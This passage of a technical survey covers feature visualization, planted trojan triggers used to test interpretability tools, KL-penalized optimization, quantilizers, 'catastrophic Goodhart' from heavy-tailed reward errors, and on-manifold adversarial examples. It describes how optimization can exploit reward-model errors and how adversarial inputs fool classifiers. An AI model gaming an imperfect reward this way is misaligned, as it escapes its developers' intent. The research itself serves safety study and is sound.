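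Both methods require access to the network's weights, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that such an attack may rarely be plausible. They have in mind a company that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from an outside auditor.

A better prior would defeat both tricks if it led the search to images that no classifier could tell from photographs, with activations no higher than photographs reach. But a company that knew the auditor's method could train its classifier on images from that method, and the classifier could recognize them by any detectable difference from photographs. Audits that use real photographs can be fooled too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold in their second method would change which photographs activate a channel most.

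### Whether the network processes a visualization like a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues then examined a network that nobody had tampered with. If a visualization of "cat" shows what GoogLeNet responds to in real cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this in each layer with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of activations from lowest to highest. They then placed the result on a scale set by photographs:

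similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

In this formula, r_vis is the correlation between visualizations of a category and photographs of it, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same category, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different categories. For example, if r_same is 0.6, r_diff is 0.4 and r_vis is 0.42, the similarity is 0.1.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with a cat visualization as with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how neural networks process natural images.

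That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The main experiment covers only one visualization method, one network and the neurons of the last layer. The correlation also counts every neuron in a layer equally, so it could be low for a visualization that activates the few neurons that matter for "cat" in the right way but differs from photographs in hundreds of others that respond to backgrounds and textures. But the result does rule out the assumption that the network processes a recognizable visualization of a cat the same way it processes a cat photograph.

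The test also cannot detect what a strong prior has added. Geirhos and colleagues note that real photographs pass it by definition. A lifelike zebra from the animal generator would probably score well too, although most of the zebra is irrelevant to the stripe neuron. The researchers present the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

### What the highest-scoring image can establish

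Some of the difficulty would remain even if a search found the true maximum without any prior. Suppose a person knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and both values. If they guess the midpoint for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule for interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. They also proved that no rule can guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

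Two neurons can have identical visualizations but respond very differently to other images. Suppose a neuron's activation is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights are positive and add up to 1, and x₁ and x₂ are pixels that run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For any such weights, the highest activation is 1, when both pixels are white, and the lowest is 0, when both are black. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, a neuron with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 has an activation of 0.99, while a neuron with those weights swapped has an activation of 0.01.

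Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. The easier question also has a reliable answer for a function with a known and sufficiently low limit on how fast it can change.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the neurons in trained networks may be far more regular. The 82% accuracy in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows that people do learn something from the images. Still, the proof means that a claim about a neuron's ordinary behaviour needs evidence beyond the image that activates it most. Geirhos and colleagues say the argument extends to the photographs that activate a neuron most, because a function's ten highest peaks do not determine the rest of it.

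### Planted faults

In most studies, nobody knows what the correct interpretation of a neuron is. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting faults in a ResNet50 and testing whether visualization tools helped people find them. Such a fault, called a trojan, makes the network give a particular wrong label whenever a trigger is present. They planted twelve by altering a small fraction of the training data and training for two more passes through it:

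- Four had a small picture as the trigger, such as a smiley face that turns any image into "bullfrog". The researchers pasted it into one training image in 3,000.
- Four had a visual style, such as jaguar fur, applied to the whole image.
- Four had an ordinary object that was already in some photographs. The researchers relabelled about one photograph in 1,500, so that, for instance, images with a fork became "cicada".

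The added training lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers then ran nine tools on the network. For each trojan and tool, 100 people saw ten visualizations and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In all, 1,000 people took part, including a group that saw the output of all nine tools at once.

The best single tool led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. Feature visualization with the Fourier basis had no convincing success. Visualizing neurons inside the network worked worse than visualizing the output neuron for the wrong label. No tool was generally successful with the style triggers.

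Of the four best tools, two used an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong label when pasted into other photographs, one searched for real image patches with the same effect, and one was feature visualization with the pattern-based encoding. So some of the stronger priors did help people here. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior, because the patch tools also optimize something different. They search for a trigger that works inside many photographs, which is closer to a trojan than an image that maximizes a class score on its own.

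People did best when shown the output of all nine tools, though the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues attribute this to the tools' different priors, which may let each tool reveal triggers that the others miss. They also caution that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so real errors may be much harder to find.

A year later, the benchmark became a public contest, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). One entry, an improved version of a generator-based patch tool, set a record. Entrants also had to identify four more triggers that the organizers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

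| Entry | Method | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | retrains a GAN to produce patches that cause the wrong label | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | uses CLIP to test the network's sensitivity to words, without making images | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | optimizes a patch, describes it in words with CLIP and redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | optimizes pixels directly under very weak priors | 3 of 4 |
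| SNAFUE | finds real image patches that cause the wrong label | 1 of 4 |

Prototype Generation argues that strong priors may make images easier to recognize while adding plausible details that the network never learned. In its own images, however, maximizing the class score tended to bring out the ordinary features of a category and obscure the planted trigger. Changing the objective only partly helped.

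Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic. But FEUD's prior can mislead, because if CLIP describes the patch wrongly, the diffusion model will draw a convincing picture of the wrong object. FEUD did guess "basket" where the trigger was a carrot, though the organizers do not trace the error to this step. Four triggers are too few to rank the methods, and nobody discovered the style triggers in this contest either.

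### Visualizations as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can accept most of these results because they do not treat a visualization as proof. Olah and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself and should be combined with other tools. On this view, researchers use a visualization to form a hypothesis and real inputs to test it. Geirhos and colleagues take a similar position. They recommend visualizations for exploration but not confirmation, and always with other evidence such as photographs from the dataset.

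In the stripe neuron example, the zebra picture suggests that the neuron responds to zebras. To test this, the researcher gives the network photographs of a plain horse, a striped shirt and a zebra with its stripes painted over. If the shirt produces a high activation and the repainted zebra a low one, the neuron responds to stripes. Because the test uses photographs, the generator's contribution to the zebra picture doesn't affect this conclusion.

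This defence works best for errors that a dataset would not reveal. Someone using photographs would discover that a network confuses forks with cicadas only if they had a photograph containing a fork and thought to check it. A synthesized image can contain a fork even if nobody has such a photograph or suspects the confusion.

Tests can correct only the hypotheses that people think of. If a neuron responds to zebras and also to a texture that the generator can't produce, the search will produce images of zebras, photographs of zebras will confirm the hypothesis, and nobody will have a reason to try the texture. Weaker priors, or several different ones, reduce this risk but make the images harder to read. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image isn't necessarily an effective explanation.

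Any prior affects which images the search finds but does not change the network's weights. A search through a generator can return lifelike animals for AlexNet, but only because it does not produce the static images that fooled the network in 2014. AlexNet will still give those images the same confident labels unless someone changes the network.

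## What it means to be confined to a learned distribution

The animal generator in the zebra example keeps a search away from static because it doesn't draw static. A confined policy, whose outputs come from a generative model's distribution or stay near it, might get similar protection. That depends on what the model excludes, and people use the phrase "within the distribution" for different properties:

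- The support is the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above zero. An output outside the support never occurs, however many samples anyone draws.
- The density measures how probable an output is compared with others. Any single exact image has a probability of zero if pixel values vary continuously, so density means probability per unit of volume.
- The typical set is the region where nearly all samples fall.

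### Samples and the densest point

Samples from a bell curve in many dimensions almost never land near its densest point, as in the 4,096-dimensional example behind EnergyDPS. If a generator's latent code has 512 numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly every sample lies between 20 and 25 units from the origin, close to √512, or 22.6. The origin is the densest point, with about 10¹¹¹ times the density found at a distance of √512.

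Samples from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian rarely fall near the origin, where the density is highest, because that region contains so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r⁵¹¹, while the density falls as e^(−r²/2). The share of samples at each distance is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks at about r = 22.6. At half that distance, the density is 10⁸³ times higher, but a shell of the same thickness has only about one part in 10¹⁵⁴ of the volume.

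Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use a standard definition from information theory. An output x is typical if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the model's own samples and ε is a small tolerance. For the 512-number code, the left side equals ½|512 − r²|. It is usually below 32 for a sample but 256 for the origin, so the test rejects the origin for being too probable. The idea is harder to apply to photographs. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the typical set is difficult to define beyond simple cases, such as distributions whose coordinates are independent.

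An atypical code can still give a normal output. StyleGAN2, a GAN that can draw faces, takes a code of 512 numbers, and a code of all zeros gives an ordinary-looking face. That face isn't necessarily the generator's most probable image, because a generator stretches some regions of code space and squeezes others. Suppose a generator takes a one-number code and leaves it unchanged near 0, where the density is 0.40. Near 2 the code's density is only 0.054, but if the generator squeezes that region a hundredfold, the outputs there have a density of 5.4.

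The most probable text is less useful than the face. A language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with almost every added word. Suppose a model asked for an essay ends the text immediately once in a million attempts. If a good 500-token essay has an average probability of 0.3 per token, its total probability is 0.3⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶¹, and the empty text is about 10²⁵⁵ times as probable. Sampling still produces an essay almost every time, because there are so many possible essays. Comparing probabilities per token doesn't help, because it favours texts that repeat one phrase, in which each further repetition is nearly certain.

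Unlike either of these, a search for a high score targets the output that another network rates highest, which may be far from the model's densest point.

### Confinement as a matter of degree

A generator whose only random input is a 512-number code can reach at most a 512-dimensional surface in pixel space, and every image off that surface is outside its support. The limit on codes is looser, because a normal distribution gives every code some density. A gradient search can therefore reach codes that sampling would almost never produce, which is why DGN-AM needed its penalty and clipping.

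Diffusion and language models can usually produce almost any output. A diffusion sampler adds Gaussian noise, which can reach any image. A language model's softmax gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so any sequence of tokens is possible unless developers shrink the support by removing the least likely tokens before sampling, as some do.

An input that is possible under a learned distribution can still be extremely improbable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for a 133-token string that would score highly on a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings). Their best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Meta's language model Llama 2-chat, which is a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². This averages about −10 nats per token, where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. Choosing uniformly at random from Llama's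 vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give each token a log-probability of −10.4 nats, so the string was, per token, only slightly more probable under Llama than under random choice.

For these models, the useful questions are how improbable an extreme output is and how much optimization can raise its probability.

### Measuring the distance from the manifold

Nobody has a formula for the image manifold, so researchers train models to approximate it. The simplest is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The difference between the original and rebuilt images roughly estimates the original's distance from the manifold.

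Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used autoencoders to judge directions instead of distances. The half of the network that turns codes into images traces out a surface with k dimensions, the length of the code. At any point on the surface, the tangent space contains the small changes that stay on it. For a proposed change v to an image, they calculated

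fraction in tangent space = ‖projection of v onto the tangent space‖ / ‖v‖

A value of 1 means the change stays on the surface, and 0 means it is perpendicular to it. A random direction gives about √(k/d), where k is the manifold's dimension and d is the number of pixel values. For small images of digits with k = 10 and d = 1,024, that is about 0.1. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, it is about 0.016 if the ImageNet manifold has 40 dimensions.

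They applied this to the gradients of classifiers on six datasets. On average, the raw gradient lay in the tangent space significantly more than a random direction would, but less than three explanation methods that smooth or adjust the gradient. Training the classifier on adversarial examples improved the alignment, but high accuracy did not guarantee it. A network's gradient therefore contains some information about real images, but a search that follows it directly also moves off the manifold.

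The measure works only if k, the length of the code, is much smaller than d, the number of pixel values, because every direction scores 1 when the two are equal. Bordt and colleagues note that the best generative models need k to be nearly as large as d. A more realistic generator can therefore be less useful for this purpose. For CIFAR-10, the researchers rebuilt each photograph with an autoencoder from a code of 144 numbers and used the rebuilt images as their data, so they measured the autoencoder's surface, which may differ from the surface of the photographs.

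### Why a model's own likelihood can mislead

One direct test for whether an image is off-manifold is whether a generative model that can calculate p(x) gives it a low probability, but this test can fail badly. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped in 2014 to detect fooling images this way. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported the failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018).

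They trained Glow on one dataset and then measured the likelihood it assigned to another. Glow is built from reversible steps, which let it calculate exact densities. The results are in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to record each pixel value using the model's probabilities. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
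| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

An image in the first two rows has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model gives a typical house number a density around 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers higher densities than the CIFAR-10 images. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than house numbers.

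Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Glow and traced the gap partly to the lower variance of the unfamiliar images. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each of 3,072 pixel values. Images with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 lie closer to the centre, where the density is higher, so their average log-density is about 0.54 bits per dimension above that of images with a standard deviation of 1. The same reasoning applies to the densest code in the 512-number example. In 2019, the researchers reported that an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried on a model trained on images of clothing, although they never saw the model generate one.

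One proposed remedy, the typicality test, rejects images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. It succeeded on several of the difficult dataset pairs, but the results for the same pair varied greatly from one generative model to another. The test also uses only one number, the likelihood, so a very strange image passes if its likelihood is average.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, review the explanations and corrections that followed:

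- Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood closely tracks how well an image compresses, and they corrected for its complexity.
- Other researchers divide the likelihood by that of a second "background" model, which often requires examples of unfamiliar data.
- Kamkari and colleagues combined the likelihood with an estimate of the local number of dimensions. A region with few dimensions can have a high density and still contain almost no probability.
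- Zhang and colleagues rejected the typical-set explanation and attributed the failures to errors in the trained models.

Bomatter and colleagues test for unfamiliar images without using the likelihood. They use a continuous normalizing flow, a model that turns noise into an image through a smooth, reversible transformation. They run it in reverse to convert the image into noise, then check whether the resulting thousands of numbers look like independent draws from a bell curve. One statistic compares the numbers' distribution with the bell curve, and the other measures repeating patterns among them. In tests of distinguishing one dataset of small images from another, this method consistently outperformed likelihood-based ones. An unfamiliar image can still pass both checks, because they are necessary but not sufficient conditions for belonging to the learned distribution.

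They also describe how such comparisons can go wrong. Heng and colleagues had built a detector to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of celebrities. When they enlarged the smaller images to match the others, the detector had a nearly perfect score of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. When they shrank the larger images instead, the score fell to 0.502, because the detector had been responding to blur in the enlarged images.

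### The closest distribution with a higher score

Optimizing a confined policy means moving its outputs toward a higher score while keeping them near the base distribution p. If KL divergence measures nearness, the closest distribution to p that reaches a required average score m is the exponential tilt that Zhou and colleagues use for visualizations. With any score s(x) in place of the activation, it is

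q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

with β ≥ 0 just large enough for the average score to reach m.

The proof needs only a few lines. Taking logarithms gives log(q_β(x)/p(x)) = β·s(x) − log Z. For any other distribution q, splitting log(q/p) into log(q/q_β) + log(q_β/p) and averaging over q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · (average score under q) − log Z

For q_β, the first term is zero and the average score is m, so its divergence from p is βm − log Z. For any other q that reaches the required average, the divergence from p is larger by at least KL(q‖q_β), which is positive because q differs from q_β.

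Developers often subtract a penalty λ·KL(q‖p) from the average score instead of setting a required level. The best distribution is then the same tilt with β = 1/λ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the tilt for a language model that maximizes its average reward under a fixed limit on the KL divergence.

Tilting cannot produce an output with zero probability under p, but it can make any other output common. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, an ordinary one with a probability of nearly 1 and a score of 1, and a rare one with a probability of 10⁻¹² and a score of 20. After tilting, the odds of the rare output are 10⁻¹² × e^(19β).

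| β | Odds of the freak output | Average score | KL divergence from p (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹² | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 1.003 | 0.003 |
| 1.45 | about 1 | about 10.5 | about 13 |
| 2 | about 30,000 | 20.0 | 27.6 |

At β = 1, the freak appears about once in 5,600 samples and barely changes the average score. At β = 2, almost every sample is the freak. Most of the change happens between β = 1.2, where the freak's share is below 1%, and β = 1.7, where it is above 99%. The freak's rarity lowers its log-odds by 27.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 10¹²), and its extra 19 points of score raise them by 19β nats, so the two effects balance at β ≈ 1.45. If the freak scored 40, they would balance at β ≈ 0.71.

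The maximum size of the score therefore matters as much as the rarity of the fooling image. Classifier guidance tilts a diffusion model by the logarithm of a probability, which cannot exceed 0, whereas a raw class score has no upper limit. If the classifier gives an ordinary image 0.9 and a fooling image 0.9999, the fooling image gains only about 0.105 nats per unit of guidance scale. If the diffusion model makes the fooling image 10⁻¹² times as likely as the ordinary one, the scale would have to be about 260 to make them equally likely.

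### Rules that cap the ratio to the base distribution

Some selection rules limit how much more likely any output can become, whatever its score. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the distribution p and keeps the one with the highest score. An output x can be kept only if it is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ, a quantity that *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses in its analysis. This probability is at most n·p(x), so best-of-n multiplies any output's probability by at most n.

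Best-of-n sampling with n = 100 raises the freak output's probability from 10⁻¹² to at most 10⁻¹⁰, however high its score is. An even chance of seeing it would take about 700 billion draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the KL divergence of best-of-n from p is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

Best-of-n and tilting can give similar results. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that if outputs are long sequences in which each step depends only on recent ones, and the reward is a sum of local rewards, the per-token divergence between the two methods shrinks to zero as the sequences grow, but n must grow exponentially with length. With a limit of 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token text needs e⁵⁰ draws, about 5 × 10²¹. For single outputs with continuous rewards, they show the two distributions are identical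 only if the reward has a maximum and falls below it in a particular exponential pattern. In the freak example, where a rare score lies far above the rest, the two methods behave very differently.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another capped rule, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. Since the top 1% contains a hundredth of the total probability, sampling only from it multiplies each remaining probability by 100. If harm is never negative, expected harm also rises at most 100-fold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the limit for the top 10% as 10-fold and describes quantilization as the best strategy among those with this kind of limit on expected harm.

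A quantilizer uses the same hard cut-off that Zhou and colleagues compared with tilting. They show that, for the same average score, the tilt is at least as close to p in KL divergence. A tilt keeps the average change small, while a cut-off limits the largest change to any one output's probability. The freak example shows how much these two measures can differ.

The cap limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If 1% of base outputs are harmful and those outputs score highest, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% will produce only harmful outputs. The caps also multiply over repeated choices. Ten separate choices from the top 1% can make a particular sequence 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely, so an event with a base probability of 10⁻¹² could become likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

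*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines a quantilizer's guarantee when designers leave part of their goal out of the score and show it through demonstrations. The guarantee holds if the missing part can do only a limited amount of good. If that good has no limit, a few very good demonstrations could offset many harmful ones in the average, and the quantilizer has no guarantee.

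Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple video-game and simulation tasks with deliberately misleading scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three, and quantilizers had better true performance. They clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations on only one task, a hopping robot, where the quantilizer copied the top 1%. On pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the theorem's rule.

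### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty makes it safe to optimize an imperfect reward. They wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an output and X is the error. The answer depends on how fast the probability of extreme values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential, as the power law 1/t³ does, and light-tailed otherwise, like a bell curve.

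They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. One such policy raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above a high threshold t to c/t. The average reward rises by about c or more, because the added probability falls on rewards greater than t. The table shows the KL divergence, in nats, that results from raising the average by at least about 10.

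| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ | Probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, which shows the heavy-tailed case, the policy produces extreme outputs 10¹³ times as often as before, but the penalty stays small because they still occur only once in 100,000 samples. The rest of the time, the policy behaves like the base model. If usefulness is light-tailed, its average stays close to the base model's while the reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exponential tilting also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because Z is infinite for every β above zero.

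The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training often raises both the reward and the divergence instead. A bounded reward rules out the problem, and strictly speaking, a model with a maximum output length has a bounded reward because it has only finitely many outputs. The theorem is still relevant if the reward is heavy-tailed up to very large values.

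They looked for that pattern in two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Starling 7B-alpha's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, while its rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. The best string their direct search found had a probability of 10⁻⁵⁸². Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find better strings, and larger or newer reward models might behave differently.

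Light tails guarantee a good result only under further conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and usefulness are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises average usefulness without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. In their counterexample, usefulness follows a bell curve, and the error is large for mediocre outputs but zero for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for extreme rewards returns mediocre outputs, because only they can have a large error that raises their reward.

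Heavy tails remain a problem even with a hard cut-off on the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average usefulness of outputs above a threshold approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer then keeps its limit on harm, but making it more selective eventually yields no extra benefit.

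## Adversarial inputs that a generator can produce

Caps and penalties limit how often a policy produces outputs that are rare under its base distribution, but they give little protection if the score is wrong about realistic outputs. To find out whether such errors exist, researchers have restricted searches to realistic inputs and looked for on-manifold adversarial examples, which are close to the data distribution but misclassified.

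### Errors on the surface of two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) created a synthetic dataset whose manifold is known exactly, so they didn't have to approximate the image manifold. Each data point has 500 coordinates and lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which one.

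In "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer et al. (2018) trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to classify which of two concentric 500-dimensional spheres each point came from. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then used gradients to search for errors, keeping every candidate on its sphere, and found some. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions the search found no errors, though it may have missed some.

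A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still have errors on the manifold. Its score is

score = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input and a negative score means "inner sphere". The network is right about every point only if each α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰.

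A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 directions, so each z² is about 1/500 and the sum is close to the average α. If that average is 0.8, the score is about −0.2, and the network classifies the point correctly. But a point on the same sphere that lies entirely along a direction where α is 1.1 has a score of +0.1, and the network assigns it to the wrong sphere. Random sampling would need around 10²⁰ draws to find an error, while a gradient search can find one directly.

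Every point on a given sphere has the same density, so neither a likelihood test nor the typicality test could detect the errors. A generator that reproduced the data distribution perfectly could also produce them.

The researchers also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this dataset. If it gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

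Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Cutting the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

The errors can be avoided. When the simpler network received a new set of points at every training step, it learned 500 correct values and made no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method, based on distances between points, that separates the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so linking every pair closer than a threshold slightly above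 1.41 connects the inner sphere's points and leaves the outer sphere's points isolated. Distances between photographs may not be this regular.

The limit on distance may not transfer to images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was 6.59 away from a typical image. A real network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away, so the geometry of the digits would allow a much more robust classifier.

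### Searching inside a learned manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for the same kind of error in images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They count an altered image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its true label stays the same, meaning the original label is still the most probable under the data distribution.

One study used four datasets. The first contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, so the drawing procedure defines its manifold exactly. The others contained handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and photographs of faces that the classifier had to label male or female. For these three, the study trained a separate generative model for each category, with a short latent code, and searched near a starting image's code for codes whose images the classifier got wrong. Keeping the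 categories separate makes it likely that a search starting from a "5" returns another "5".

Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples, made by changing pixels directly, left the manifold almost at a right angle. For the letters, the closest point on the manifold to an altered image was nearly always the original image. They explain that a well-trained classifier has a loss near zero everywhere on the nearby part of the manifold, so moving along it gains an attacker very little. Bordt and colleagues found that gradients lie in the tangent space more than random directions do, but such gradients can still point mostly away from the manifold.

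On-manifold adversarial examples existed in all four datasets, though they were significantly harder to find. The search made changes that a person can see and describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten "8" or the collar of a pullover. These examples also show a weakness in the definition, because the true label of an "8" that has lost part of its shape is a matter of judgment. The learned models were imperfect, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

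The researchers varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. The success rate of the on-manifold search fell along with the classifier's ordinary test error. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes that the search finds faster than random testing would. The two rates were clearly linked for letters and digits, but less so for clothing, where the generative models were less accurate.

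Training on these adversarial inputs improved ordinary accuracy, as expected if they are ordinary mistakes. The gain was largest for letters when there were few training images. It was smaller for digits and faded for clothing, but training on worst-case shifts, rotations and similar changes, without a generative model, restored the gain. When a single generative model covered all categories, the benefit disappeared and accuracy fell slightly, because altered images too often crossed into another category while keeping their old label.

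By contrast, more data barely changed how often ordinary pixel attacks succeeded against normally trained networks, although it lowered their test error. Training on ordinary adversarial examples made networks more robust, but they needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy. A classifier can become more accurate on realistic images without becoming more robust to off-manifold ones. The experiments used small networks and small, simple images, so accuracy and off-manifold robustness may be less independent in larger systems.

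### Images made from scratch

An attacker can generate an adversarial image from scratch instead of altering a real one. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN that takes a category and a random code, and searched for codes whose images the target classifier would misclassify. They call the results unrestricted adversarial examples and count an image as a success only if people still see the intended category, as judged by a majority of five online workers.

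Two of the classifiers that read handwritten digits came with mathematical guarantees that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could cause errors on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images. People assigned the intended digit to 86.6% and 88.8% of the generated images that fooled these classifiers. The guarantees still hold because they cover only images close to a given example, and the generated images need not be close to any.

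The other classifiers had trained on ordinary adversarial examples:

| Data | Accuracy on real images | Success of pixel attacks | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces (male or female) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The last two columns measure different things. A pixel attack starts from a given image and may fail to fool the classifier, whereas the researchers asked people to judge only generated images that had already fooled it. The 85.2% is therefore the share of those images that people placed in the intended category. The classifier labels 98.4% of real digits correctly, so the 85.2% does not mean that it gets most realistic digits wrong.

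Song and colleagues also tested how natural their images looked. They showed people pairs of digits, one real and one adversarial, and asked which was adversarial, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People spotted digits generated to fool the first guaranteed classifier 76.8% of the time. They spotted 92.9% of digits altered by a pixel attack strong enough to fool that classifier about as often as the generated digits did. The generated digits looked more natural than the pixel-attacked ones, but people could still often tell them from real digits.

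Most of the errors were specific to the network under attack. A network of the same design but without adversarial training correctly labelled 95.1% of the images that had fooled the first. The two classifiers with robustness guarantees correctly labelled 77.1% and 84.3% of them, compared with 95.8% and 98.2% of real digits.

Song and colleagues explain why a generator does not remove adversarial inputs. A generator followed by a classifier is a network whose input is the latent code, and small changes to many code entries add up. Suppose the score depends on 100 code entries, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Moving every entry by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score adds 5 to it, while moving each by 0.1 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the same argument for pixels. Here it assumes that the combined network is nearly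 linear.

### Patches that people can read

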